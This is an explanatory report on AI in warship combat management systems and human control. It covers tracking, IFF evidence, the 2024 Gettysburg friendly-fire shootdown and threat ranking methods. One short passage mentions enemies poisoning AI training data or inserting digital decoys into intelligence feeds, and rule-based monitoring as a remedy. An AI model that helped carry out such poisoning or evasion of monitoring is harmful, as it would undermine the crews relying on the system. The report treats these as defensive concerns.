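# AI in Combat Management Systems and the Question of Human Control

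## What a combat management system does and where AI enters it

A combat management system (CMS) is the software and consoles that connect a warship's sensors, crew and weapons. It combines data from the radars, sonars, cameras and radio receivers into one picture of the ship's surroundings, helps the crew judge what is dangerous, and sends their orders to the missiles, guns and decoys. The French electronics company Thales, in *Naval Combat Management system*, describes it as the ship's "central command and decision-making element". Manufacturers are now adding artificial intelligence to these systems, mostly as decision support, which informs the crew or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. How much of the decision the person actually keeps depends a good deal on which part of the system uses AI and what kind of AI it is.

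This report focuses on warships, but it uses land cases where the naval record is limited. Armies and air forces use air defence command systems for much the same job, and some points are better documented on land. For instance, inquiries were published after US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The operations room

The captain and the watch of a modern warship fight the ship from the operations room (the US Navy calls it the combat information center), not the bridge. The room is full of consoles and usually has no windows. For most of the people in it, the picture on the CMS display is the only evidence of what is outside.

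The captain is responsible for the ship's weapons and usually delegates running the fight to a watch officer, whom the US Navy calls the tactical action officer and the Royal Navy the principal warfare officer. Sensor operators adjust the radars and sonars and deal with interference. Other operators merge duplicate contacts, delete false ones and label each object in the tactical picture. Electronic warfare operators listen for radar emissions from ships, aircraft and missiles, which often reveal the type of the source. An air warfare officer concentrates on air threats and proposes engagements, and weapon operators carry out the orders that follow. Titles and crew numbers differ between navies, and a patrol boat may give several of these jobs to one person.

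### The engagement chain

From the first radar echo to the check on whether the target is gone, an engagement runs through seven steps.

1. Detect: a sensor takes in reflected radar energy, sound, heat or radio emissions and puts out a contact, which is a position or a bearing at one moment.
2. Track: the CMS takes in successive contacts, often from several sensors, and puts out a track, its running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity.
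3. Identify: the crew and the software take in the track's behaviour, its emissions and any reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and produce a label (friendly, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile) along with the kind of object it is.
4. Evaluate: threat evaluation takes in the labelled tracks and the things the ship has to defend, and produces a ranking by danger.
5. Assign: weapon assignment takes in that ranking and the state of the ship's weapons, and produces a plan of which weapon to use against which threat, and when.
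6. Engage: the weapon system takes in the plan and an order to fire, and produces a launch, with guidance afterwards for missiles that need it.
7. Assess: the sensors take in what is left after the intercept, and the crew judges whether the target is destroyed, still coming or unclear.

An IFF query is a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. An aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile, since it may be a civil aircraft or a friendly one with a broken transponder.

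Official descriptions of combat management systems often leave out steps. In *Aegis Modernization Program*, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, summarizes the main American system in four verbs: detect, track, engage and destroy. This summary omits identification, threat evaluation and weapon assignment, which require the most judgement and are where much of the new AI is used. Errors in these steps also affect later ones. If the crew or the software labels an airliner hostile, the threat ranking will treat it as a hostile aircraft, and the system may then correctly calculate a weapon assignment for the wrong target.

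The main reason to automate any of these steps is lack of time. A radar can detect targets only slightly beyond the visible horizon, out to roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. An antenna 20 metres above the water can therefore first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile takes about 90 seconds to arrive at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, and about 35 seconds at 800 metres a second. All seven steps have to fit into that time, preferably twice in case the first shot misses.

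### From paper plots to replaceable software

Until the middle of the twentieth century, people did all this by hand. Radar and sonar operators called out their contacts, sailors marked them on a shared plot, and the commander directed weapons from the plot. This took a lot of people in a small space. Each ship also had only its own view, so two ships might fire at the same attacker while nobody fired at another. Picket ships posted far out gave more warning, but they normally had to relay what they saw by voice.

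Soon after the Second World War, the Royal Navy built an early system for tracking radar contacts by machine. An operator used a joystick to place a pointer over a radar blip and pressed a button. Analogue circuits then moved the pointer at the contact's estimated speed, much as modern systems do. Canada tried a digital computer built with vacuum tubes, but it filled almost all the free space on the minesweeper that carried it. Transistors made digital computers practical aboard ships. The US Navy began work on the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) in 1956 and installed it on three ships, including the carrier *Oriskany*, for trials in October 1961. Radio data links let the ships share a single computed tactical picture.

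By the late 1960s the US Navy had concluded that its ships reacted too slowly to anti-ship missiles, and it responded with the programme it renamed Aegis in 1969. Aegis went to sea on a trials ship in 1973 and entered service with the cruiser *Ticonderoga* in 1983. Its radar can search for targets, track well over a hundred of them and guide missiles at the same time. The command-and-decision part of Aegis grew out of the NTDS function for threat evaluation and weapon assignment, so software was helping with those two tasks decades before anyone marketed it as AI.

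The way software reaches the ship has changed recently. New capability used to require expensive new hardware on board. Biehn (2021), in *AEGIS Baseline 10 and SPY-6 Integration & Path to Navy Operational Architecture*, a US Navy briefing, named a common library of Aegis source code as the foundation for an Integrated Combat System, one software suite for the surface fleet. The system was still a concept two years later, Eckstein (2023) reported in *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'*. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the director of surface warfare, wanted it to make upgrades cheaper and to let the combat systems of a group of ships jointly determine the best course of action, based on each ship's position and remaining munitions. Decision aids would then help people act on the result quickly.

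The US Navy chose Lockheed Martin as a contractor in September 2023 (Lockheed Martin, 2023). The fighting in the Red Sea then showed the practical value of fast updates. The Navy and the company fielded new software to destroyers that were shooting down Houthi missiles and drones, according to *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024). In May 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced delivery of the first version built for the Integrated Combat System, along with a six-month cycle of updates and certifications. The package lays the groundwork for containers, sealed units of software that engineers can replace one at a time. The company does not mention AI in the announcement, but a ship can receive new classifiers on the same six-month schedule.

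Testing takes much longer than the interval between updates. The US Navy received its first destroyer with the newest Aegis generation, Baseline 10, in June 2023, began operational testing in fiscal year 2024, and expects to finish in fiscal year 2028, according to DOT&E. At one update every six months, eight or more would come out during testing. For the older Baseline 9 series, DOT&E found continuing concerns about the stability of the display software and the radar, and too little data to judge how effective the series is in operation. Its assessment of one recent variant's effectiveness is classified. These findings all concern conventional software, and the behaviour of AI components is harder to predict.

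### Three kinds of component sold as AI

Manufacturers use "AI" for technologies that have little in common. *Thales AI in Real Use* (Thales, 2026) lists machine learning, symbolic AI, optimisation and rule-based knowledge together as the AI technologies used in SkyView, the company's air defence command system. Thales says SkyView's symbolic identification process is more than 30 years old. The new part is a tool that helps operators tell false tracks from real objects such as drones. Thales says the tool speeds up classification by a factor of 120, but gives no figure for how often it is wrong.

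A hand-written rule, the oldest kind, states a condition and a consequence. For example, a rule might mark a track as suspect if it flies above a set speed, heads for the ship, gives no IFF reply and lies outside every civil air route. An engineer can read such a rule and say what the system will do with any given track, and a tester can try cases on both sides of each threshold. Rules still fail, because a few hundred of them interact in ways that nobody listed, and the writers may never have imagined the case that matters. But when the output is wrong, someone can find the rule that produced it and change it. Some rules extend to firing weapons, depending on the engagement mode, the setting that determines which steps need a person's action.

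Optimisation algorithms search among possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated measure. If eight interceptors are each assigned to exactly one of five attackers, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible plans, which a computer can compare in a minute but a person cannot. The measure and the input values determine the answer, and on small problems a tester can check it against an exhaustive search. This check cannot show whether the input values are right, such as the assumed chance that a given missile hits a given target, or whether the captain would have chosen that measure. A small change in the inputs may also rearrange the plan, which makes it hard for an operator to follow.

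Developers train a model by feeding it labelled examples, such as radar returns from birds and from drones, and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the decision procedure, and reading those numbers does not reveal in any usable way what the model will do with a new case. Testers therefore have to try it on a sample of cases. If a classifier makes no mistakes in n independent trials, they can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it makes fewer than one error in a thousand takes around 3,000 faultless trials, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Navies have few recordings to test with for some cases, such as a new enemy missile or an airliner off its route during a battle.

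An enemy will also try to change the conditions. Thales acknowledges in *AI on the front line* that decoys can fool an AI system as they fool people, and that an attacker may poison the training data or slip digital decoys into the intelligence feeds. As one remedy, its cybersecurity specialist Katarzyna Kapusta proposes monitoring the AI's behaviour against predefined rules. In effect, this puts rules that engineers can read around an AI component that they cannot. The rules should catch the failures their writers anticipated but may miss others.

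Updating a rule also differs from updating a learned model. An engineer who edits one rule can usually work out which tracks the edit affects. Retraining a model on new data may change its output on tracks unrelated to the reason for the update, so the tester has to run the whole test set again. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to ask which of the seven steps contains a learned model, and what the crew or the software does with its output, than to ask whether the system has AI.

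### What is at sea in 2026

Public evidence suggests that learned models are further along in sensors than in the CMS itself. According to Thales's own figures, AI in the radar of a French Atlantique 2 patrol aircraft calculated the dimensions of hundreds of targets in seconds during a 2023 trial, a task that had previously taken several minutes. The company planned to integrate the AI in 2025. It also sells learned software that detects mines in sonar images and drones in ground radar returns. These tasks are narrow and people can check the results afterwards, which may be why learned models were applied to them first.

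Thales says its own CMS, Tacticos, is in service on more than 200 vessels in over 25 navies, and describes the system's identification and classification as "rule-based". The company also says that testing is starting on a new generation of command systems designed around AI, but does not say whether a new Tacticos is among them. None of the twenty defence entries in the June 2026 compendium has Tacticos in its title, while SkyView has its own entry.

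SETIS, the CMS of the French shipbuilder Naval Group, is also at sea. *[FDI] Jack of all trades, master of all*, a company page about its new frigate, calls the system combat proven, citing combat in the Red Sea. Naval Group's *[FDI] Smart, Sharp and Rational* (2026) says the same frigate has "significant growth potential" for AI, which implies that the AI will come later. In the next generation of SETIS, AI agents would classify tracks and help to identify them, compare live sensor data with past intelligence to spot abnormal behaviour, and recommend courses of action, including weapon engagement, according to *Inside Naval Group's Next-Gen SETIS Combat Management System* (2026), which Naval News published after a press visit. The article gives no date for fielding. Naval Group was already showing a prototype interface for a future operations room in *[Showroom episode 6/6] Destination*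 (2021), so a demonstration is weak evidence that a product is near.

The new SETIS would let crews load new modules at sea, including threat algorithms, without a restart or "lengthy requalification cycles", and this feature deserves more suspicion than the rest. It may be reasonable for a rule with a known effect, but when a model has been retrained, requalification would show what else had changed. Naval Group and Thales will share some of this work, since Naval Group has taken a 20% stake in Thales' AI unit cortAIx France, and Naval Today's *Naval Group backs Thales' cortAIx to tackle AI integration in defense systems* (2026) lists decision support among the areas of cooperation.

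South Korea's Hanwha Systems claims to have gone further. It showed a prototype of an AI-equipped CMS in 2023 and a more developed one in 2025. Naval News' *Hanwha Systems Showcase AI-Powered CMS and Advanced IBS* (2025) describes the later version. According to the company, the system identifies targets automatically, separates hostile, friendly and civilian vessels, models threats, analyses engagement options and corrects gunfire, and the crew can talk to it through a language model. Hanwha says it aims to cut both the number of people in the operations room and the work each one does. This affects human control, because the operators who are removed might have noticed when the system mislabelled a vessel.

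None of that is in service on a destroyer yet. Hanwha plans to introduce the AI functions in Baseline 4.0 of its CMS, starting with the KDDX destroyer. The KDDX is only now entering detailed design and construction of the lead ship, Naval News reports in *South Korea's KDDX Enters Detailed Design and Lead Ship Construction Phase*. The development contract runs to 2029 and covers six ships, according to Lee in *Hanwha Systems Wins KRW 540 Billion Contract*. Hanwha's CMS order for a minehunting vessel uses the earlier Baseline 3.1, Majumdar writes in *Hanwha Systems to build CMS for South Korean navy minesweeper*. Asia Economy reports that Hanwha has supplied the CMS for nearly every ship in the South Korean navy, so Baseline 4.0 could spread widely if it works.

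Like Thales, Naval Group and Hanwha give no error rates with these descriptions. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still seeking AI that could reduce the confusion of missile defence.

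## How the system builds tracks and decides what they are

Every later step of an engagement depends on the track, but a track can show an aircraft in the wrong place, carry another aircraft's label or correspond to nothing real. Navies publish little about the tracking code in their combat systems, but engineers who track cars and small boats have published detailed descriptions of the standard methods.

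### From echoes to tracks

A radar sends out pulses and measures how long each echo takes to return, with each microsecond of delay corresponding to about 150 metres of range. Waves, rain and birds return echoes too, so the processor keeps only those above a set strength. If engineers set this threshold low, the crew gets many false contacts, but if they set it high, the radar misses small missiles. Each scan produces a list of contacts, each with a range, a bearing and perhaps a height or closing speed. The list doesn't link a contact to the one the same aircraft produced on the previous scan.

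The software has to make that link, a task engineers call data association. The number of objects is also unknown, so *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018), a study of radar tracking in cities, uses the word "track" instead of "target". The tracker in that study needs two scans to start a track, because two positions give a first estimate of speed.

*Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) describes the rest of the cycle for cars on a road. The tracker first predicts where each track should be at the time of the new scan. It accepts only contacts within a region around the prediction, called a gate, and then matches contacts to tracks one to one, starting with the closest pairs. Unmatched contacts start tentative tracks, which the tracker confirms after enough further matches. It deletes a track after more than 50 missed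 frames in a row, or about five seconds. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 1.25 kilometres in that time, so a warship would need different settings.

"Closest" here accounts for uncertainty. The usual measure is d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − ẑ), where z is the measured position, ẑ is the predicted one and S describes their combined uncertainty. A gap of 300 metres practically rules out a match if both positions are accurate to 20 metres, but is normal if they are accurate only to 200.

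After a match, many trackers update the estimate with a Kalman filter, which averages the prediction and the measurement, weighting each by its reliability. Suppose the prediction puts an aircraft 10.0 kilometres away with a standard error of 200 metres, and the radar measures 10.3 kilometres with a standard error of 100 metres. The measurement gets a weight of 200² / (200² + 100²) = 0.8. The new estimate is 10.0 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 10.24 kilometres, and its standard error falls to about 89 metres.

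When the radar misses an object for a scan, the filter can run its prediction step alone, and the track coasts on its last estimated course. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) describes a robot boat that tracks other vessels this way. Each missed scan increases the track's uncertainty and widens the gate, which may eventually take in a contact from a neighbouring aircraft. If two aircraft cross or fly close together, their tracks can swap, leaving each label on the wrong aircraft.

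The system can reduce this risk by not committing to a single match. *State Estimation* (2026) describes joint probabilistic data association, which updates a track with an average of all the contacts in its gate, weighted by the probability that each one belongs to the track. One contact can then contribute to several tracks. The drawback is that the tracks of two aircraft in close formation may drift together.

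### Merging sensors and data links

Among a warship's other sensors, a radio receiver that picks up an aircraft's radar gives a bearing and often the type of radar, but no range. A camera gives a precise bearing and, at short distances, an image. Software can combine such readings in one filter, with a separate error estimate for each. *Real Time Lidar and Radar High-Level Fusion for Obstacle Detection and Tracking* (2018) does this with a laser scanner and a radar, and assumes that obstacles move at constant velocity between readings. A weaving missile breaks this assumption, and its next contact may fall outside the gate, so that the tracker drops the old track and starts a new one without a label.

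Other ships and aircraft contribute over data links. Kevin Eyer, a retired US Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that every unit equipped with Link 16, the main American data link, automatically transmits its identity and location. This message is called PPLI, for precise participant location and identification. A separate network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into a single track they share.

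Pooling also introduces errors. If two ships' bearings disagree by one degree, an aircraft 50 kilometres away appears in two places about 870 metres apart. The software may treat it as two aircraft, with a friendly label on one track and none on the other. Ships can also pass wrong labels over the link. If one ship marks an airliner as hostile, the same label on a second ship's display looks like confirmation, although nobody on the second ship has checked it.

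### Evidence about identity

Position and speed do not establish whose aircraft it is. The most direct evidence is a reply to an IFF query. The current military version, Mode 5, encrypts the exchange so that only friendly units can answer, so a valid reply is strong evidence of a friend. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, partly because transponders break. US investigators thought the transponder had probably failed on the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, as Shukla recounts in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026). The side that sends the query may also be at fault. After friendly fire brought down three F-15s over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* left open whether all three jets had failed to reply or the crew or software receiving the replies had failed to recognise them.

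The watch therefore looks for other evidence. Flight plans and the carrier's schedule show which aircraft should be in the area, and civil airliners follow published routes and transmit their own codes. An aircraft's behaviour may fit a landing approach or an attack. Its radar emissions may reveal its type, although several countries can fly the same type. The crew also has to match each piece of evidence to the right track. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* apparently attributed another aircraft's military IFF reply to Iran Air flight 655 before shooting down the airliner.

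How a crew treats an ambiguous track depends on which mistake would do more harm. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study of friendly fire for the US Congress, distinguishes mistaking a friend or neutral for an enemy from mistaking an enemy for a friend. Because a carrier is so valuable, the Navy's wartime rule is to assume that an aircraft approaching it is hostile unless the aircraft can show that it is friendly, or at least not a threat. Forces that defend a wide area with many scattered targets can give an unknown aircraft more benefit of the doubt, because a single attacker who gets through does less harm.

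The same study cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared if the forces had either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect IFF. No real system is perfect, but the result suggests that good information of one kind can make up for failures in the other. A ship that has trouble with both its data links and its IFF cannot rely on either to make up for the other.

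### How much silence proves

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the meaning of silence depends on the condition of the IFF system. Suppose that half of the unidentified aircraft approaching a ship are friendly and half are hostile, and that a hostile aircraft never answers. Friendly aircraft fail to answer 2% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly:

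P(friendly | silent) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02

A captain who fires on a silent aircraft would hit a friend about once in fifty times. Now suppose that an unreported fault on the ship makes half of the friendly aircraft appear silent:

P(friendly | silent) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

One in three silent aircraft is now friendly. The display looks the same, and a watch team that has not heard of the fault will still assume that a silent aircraft has a 2% chance of being friendly.

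The result also depends on how many friendly aircraft the watch expects. If a strike has just ended and jets are returning, the watch might reasonably assume that nine in ten approaching aircraft are friendly. The table shows the chance that a silent aircraft is friendly under each assumption.

| Friendly aircraft that fail to answer | Half of approaching aircraft are friendly | Nine in ten are friendly |
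|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 15% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |

Repeating the query does not help if the same broken equipment blocks every reply, because later silences add no evidence to the first. Treating ten queries as independent, each with a 50% chance of going unanswered, would wrongly put a friendly aircraft's chance of staying silent throughout at 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The same problem arises when two supposedly separate sources, such as IFF and Link 16, pass through the same faulty software.

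### The Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second one. The two fliers in the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy released a redacted report of its investigation on 4 December 2025. Much of the report concerns IFF faults that the watch did not know about.

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the strike group of the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the two had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days, and that a shortage of supply tankers had cut a pre-deployment exercise from ten days to two. *Gettysburg* arrived in the Red Sea on 18 December, and three days later the group carried out its first strike on Houthi forces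 in Yemen. The cruiser took no part in planning the strike. According to Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who analysed the report, its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters.

The cruiser's equipment had also been failing. Shukla writes that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the IFF system failed and needed resetting five times, and nobody reported this up the chain of command. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators' list of symptoms, which included stale IFF returns, missing Mode 5 returns and IFF data that did not match CEC. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was also down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Zulu time (UTC), which is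 three hours behind local time in the Red Sea. The Navy had already found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main interoperability system early in the deployment, according to Business Insider.

By 11 p.m. Zulu the strike group had spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones. A helicopter was landing on *Gettysburg*, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the engagement. The radar of the E-2D Hawkeye, the early-warning aircraft overhead, was also malfunctioning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch in the operations room changed over and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The watch therefore had both inputs to the calculation above wrong, since it expected few friendly aircraft in the air and assumed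 that any still flying would answer.

Two Super Hornets were coming in to land. In Shukla's chronology, the cruiser detected two incoming tracks at 11:23 p.m. and announced an engagement at 11:24. The tracks appeared as "unknown", and the ship's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet was passing through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, roughly half the speed of a typical subsonic anti-ship missile. It had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, and its aircrew had switched off their electronic warfare equipment for the landing. They saw *Gettysburg* launch an SM-2 missile and assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit.

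About 40 seconds after the first launch, *Gettysburg* fired another SM-2 at the second jet, five nautical miles behind. The pilot accelerated with the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the aircraft. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

The strike group had signs of the mistake almost immediately. At 11:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile, and then a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

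The group was using "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement unless a superior stops him. Investigators found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). But the admiral would have had only about 40 seconds to understand the error and get an order through. Most of the five-minute delay came after both launches. It put other friendly aircraft at risk but did not cause the launches.

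People made the decision to fire. Shukla names the officer in charge of air warfare on the cruiser, the tactical action officer and the captain as involved. Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found it wrong given all the information available. They believed the captain had low situation awareness and the operations room team could not help the captain regain it. The captain left the ship in January 2025, and the Navy has not disclosed who else it held accountable.

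Investigators also found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. This seems harsh on the operators who had just taken over, because nobody had told them that their best evidence was unreliable, but the jets' speed and their contact with the approach controllers suggested that they were not missiles. Misplaced trust in the equipment contributed to the error. The report, as quoted by Air Force Times, describes an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes the crew's over-reliance on information from the ship's technology.

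Public accounts differ on how much the equipment contributed. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not speak up firmly enough. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed. Both accounts are incomplete. In passages quoted by TWZ, the report lists the poor condition of the cruiser's IFF and Link 16 among the grounds for its conclusion, and the Navy's later repairs also suggest that the equipment contributed. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability fault existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. Another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy has also started 15 training initiatives.

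Before the report came out, Eyer gave a more specific explanation, citing people he does not name. By his account, the cruiser's command-and-decision software repeatedly held up Mode 5 messages, Link 16 positions and electronic warfare reports. One operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the software. Press accounts of the investigation do not confirm these details. If Eyer is right, three apparently independent kinds of evidence depended on the same faulty program.

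Eyer also writes that the cruiser's missile system prevents the crew from firing on a target that has sent a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard works only if the ship receives the reply, so the fault that made the jets look unknown could also have disabled the last technical barrier to shooting them down.

None of these accounts attributes the error to machine learning. The technical faults they describe are in conventional equipment and software.

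### Where learned classifiers come in

A learned classifier might have helped *Gettysburg*, because it can provide evidence that does not depend on a reply from the aircraft. Some models can separate real objects from clutter before or during tracking, as the new tool in Thales's SkyView does. Others can recognise a ship in a camera image or match a radar signal to a type of transmitter. A model can also work on the track itself, learning from recorded flights how the speed, height and course of a landing jet differ from those of a missile. Anomaly detectors learn the patterns of normal traffic and flag tracks that depart from them.

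The US Navy is buying image recognition for five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that Applied Intuition will supply a system that detects, tracks and classifies vessels with cameras and infrared sensors. On the bridge, it alerts the crew to vessels on potentially dangerous courses. In the operations room, it displays detected vessels with their classifications and predicted movements. An earlier project, the Data Edge Collection Kit, gathered thousands of hours of data aboard ships to train such models. Naval Today mentions no connection to weapons, and much of the system's purpose seems to be safe navigation. But the crew in the operations room may also use the classifications to help judge whether a vessel is a threat.

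The system will keep collecting data at sea, and the ships can receive new versions of its software without returning to port. This should help it identify vessels that the fleet meets often. It will help less with types that the fleet has rarely encountered, and the crew may not know which types those are.

Britain has also been collecting training data. The UK government's May 2025 announcement, *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*, describes five days of recordings at Portland Harbour. Naval vessels, ground vehicles and crewed and uncrewed aircraft took part in mission-based scenarios while teams gathered visual, infrared and radar data to develop automatic target recognition. The government says the technology will support human decision-making, not replace it. Recording the same scene with several sensors lets developers compare what each one picks up.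 But five days in one harbour cover only a small range of weather and backgrounds. The vehicles taking part presumably belonged to Britain and its partners, and recordings of an enemy's newest missiles are much harder to get.

A standard classifier divides its confidence among the classes in its training data. Unless developers add a way to reject unfamiliar inputs, it will assign a new missile to whichever known class fits best, possibly with high confidence. Rare classes are a problem even when they are in the data. If 10 of 10,000 training examples are missiles, a model can label nothing a missile and still be right 99.9% of the time, so training for overall accuracy does little to teach it the difference. Developers can give the rare examples more weight or add simulated ones, though the model may then learn quirks of the simulator. A model may also learn the background instead of the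 object, for example if every recording of a certain patrol boat comes from the same harbour.

Anomaly detectors do not need examples of enemy missiles, but an unusual track is not necessarily hostile. It could be an airliner avoiding a storm or a damaged fighter returning by a direct route. During an attack, much of the traffic may depart from the normal pattern. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the strike group had reassigned jets from the strike to defend the group against drones and missiles, which surprised even the cruiser's captain.

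In September 2026, the Pentagon sought missile-defence AI for some of the same tasks. Peck reports that the call came from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. According to the call, current tools have trouble separating objects that are close together, following new threats and keeping their threat models up to date. Separating such objects is partly a data association problem, and a better classifier will not solve it if the tracker has already mixed up their contacts. The planned software would combine radar with live video, satellite images and classified intelligence reports. Combining sources could compensate for a weak one, provided the crew finds out when one of the others has failed.

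*Gettysburg* would have been a relatively favourable case for a classifier that works on speed, height and course. The Navy could supply plenty of recordings of Super Hornets coming in to land, but fewer of Houthi missiles. In the example with the faulty IFF, a silent aircraft has a 33% chance of being friendly. If the classifier recognises 95% of landing jets and mistakes 5% of missiles for jets, the label "jet" raises that chance to about 90%. If it mistakes 40% of missiles for jets because it was trained on few of them, the label raises the chance to only about 54%. These numbers are also invented, and a crew would need the real ones to know how far to rely on the label. Naval Today gives no error rates for the system going onto the five destroyers.

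## How threats are ranked and weapons assigned

Once the tracks have labels, the next step is to decide which to deal with first and what to fire at each. Engineers often build threat evaluation and weapon assignment as one function, called TEWA, but they are different kinds of problem. Weapon assignment is a mathematical problem that has a best answer once its inputs are set. Threat evaluation produces the most important of those inputs, and no calculation can prove that they are correct.

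### What goes into a threat score

Most methods start from geometry. The closest point of approach is the point where a track would pass nearest the ship if both kept their course and speed. If r is the track's position relative to the ship and v is its relative velocity, the track reaches that point after a time t = −(r·v)/|v|², at a distance of |r + tv|. An aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second and four degrees off the direct line to the ship, would pass about 2.8 kilometres away in roughly 160 seconds. If the tracker's estimate of its course is wrong by four degrees, the aircraft may be flying straight at the ship or may pass 5.6 kilometres away.

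Time to impact is usually a better guide to urgency than distance. A drone 10 kilometres away at 50 metres a second needs 200 seconds to arrive, while a missile 40 kilometres away at 800 metres a second needs only 50. Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009), in *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm*, object that most systems calculate this time from a constant speed, which they call "quite unrealistic". Their algorithm keeps recalculating speed along each axis, which matters for anti-ship missiles that accelerate on the final approach and so arrive sooner than a constant-speed estimate predicts.

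Naeem and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to do damage, from intent, the will to do it. Type, speed and weapon range are evidence of capability, while heading, speed and altitude are evidence of intent. A good threat score needs both. A bomber with long-range missiles can attack without coming near the ship, so its closest point of approach is a poor measure of the danger. Intent is harder to estimate, since a jet returning to its carrier descends towards the strike group, as an attacking jet may.

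The last main input is the value of whatever the threat may hit. A warship often defends other ships as well as itself, and two identical missiles get different scores if one is heading for a carrier and the other for an empty supply ship. Naeem and colleagues assign every defended asset a priority and a vulnerability index. The software also has to estimate which asset a missile is heading for, but the same course may fit several ships when they sail close together.

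### From inputs to a ranking

The simplest way to rank threats is with a list of rules. For example, a track less than 60 seconds from impact might rank as a high threat, and one between 60 and 180 seconds away as a medium threat. Such rules are easy to read and test, but a missile whose estimated time to impact flickers between 59 and 61 seconds will keep switching between high and medium, even though the danger has hardly changed.

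Fuzzy logic smooths out these jumps by letting a track belong partly to two categories. Suppose a close track's speed counts as 60% "fast" and 40% "medium". One rule gives close, fast tracks a score of 1, and another gives close, medium-speed tracks 0.5. The track's score is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and it rises gradually if the track speeds up. The rules remain readable, but their number grows quickly with the number of inputs. The air defence model in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) has five inputs with three levels each and one with five, which makes 3⁵ × 5 = 1,215 possible rules. Its designers leave out some rules because the situations they cover are unlikely. The model may then have no rule for an unusual track, the kind the crew most needs help with.

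Someone also has to decide how much weight each input gets. In *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process*, Sahni and Das (2026) derive the weights from expert opinion. An expert compares six criteria in pairs, making 15 judgements, and in their table altitude counts nine times as much as speed. The method then ranks targets by their closeness to an ideal "most threatening" case. In their sample of nine targets, it ranks a ballistic missile first and a single fighter eighth. The fuzzy rules behind that sample, however, rate the fighter as a high threat and the missile as only a medium one. The paper is weak evidence about real air defence, since its simulation has subsonic A-10 attack aircraft flying at Mach 2.5. But it does show that two plausible procedures can disagree sharply about the same targets, and the mathematics does not settle which is right.

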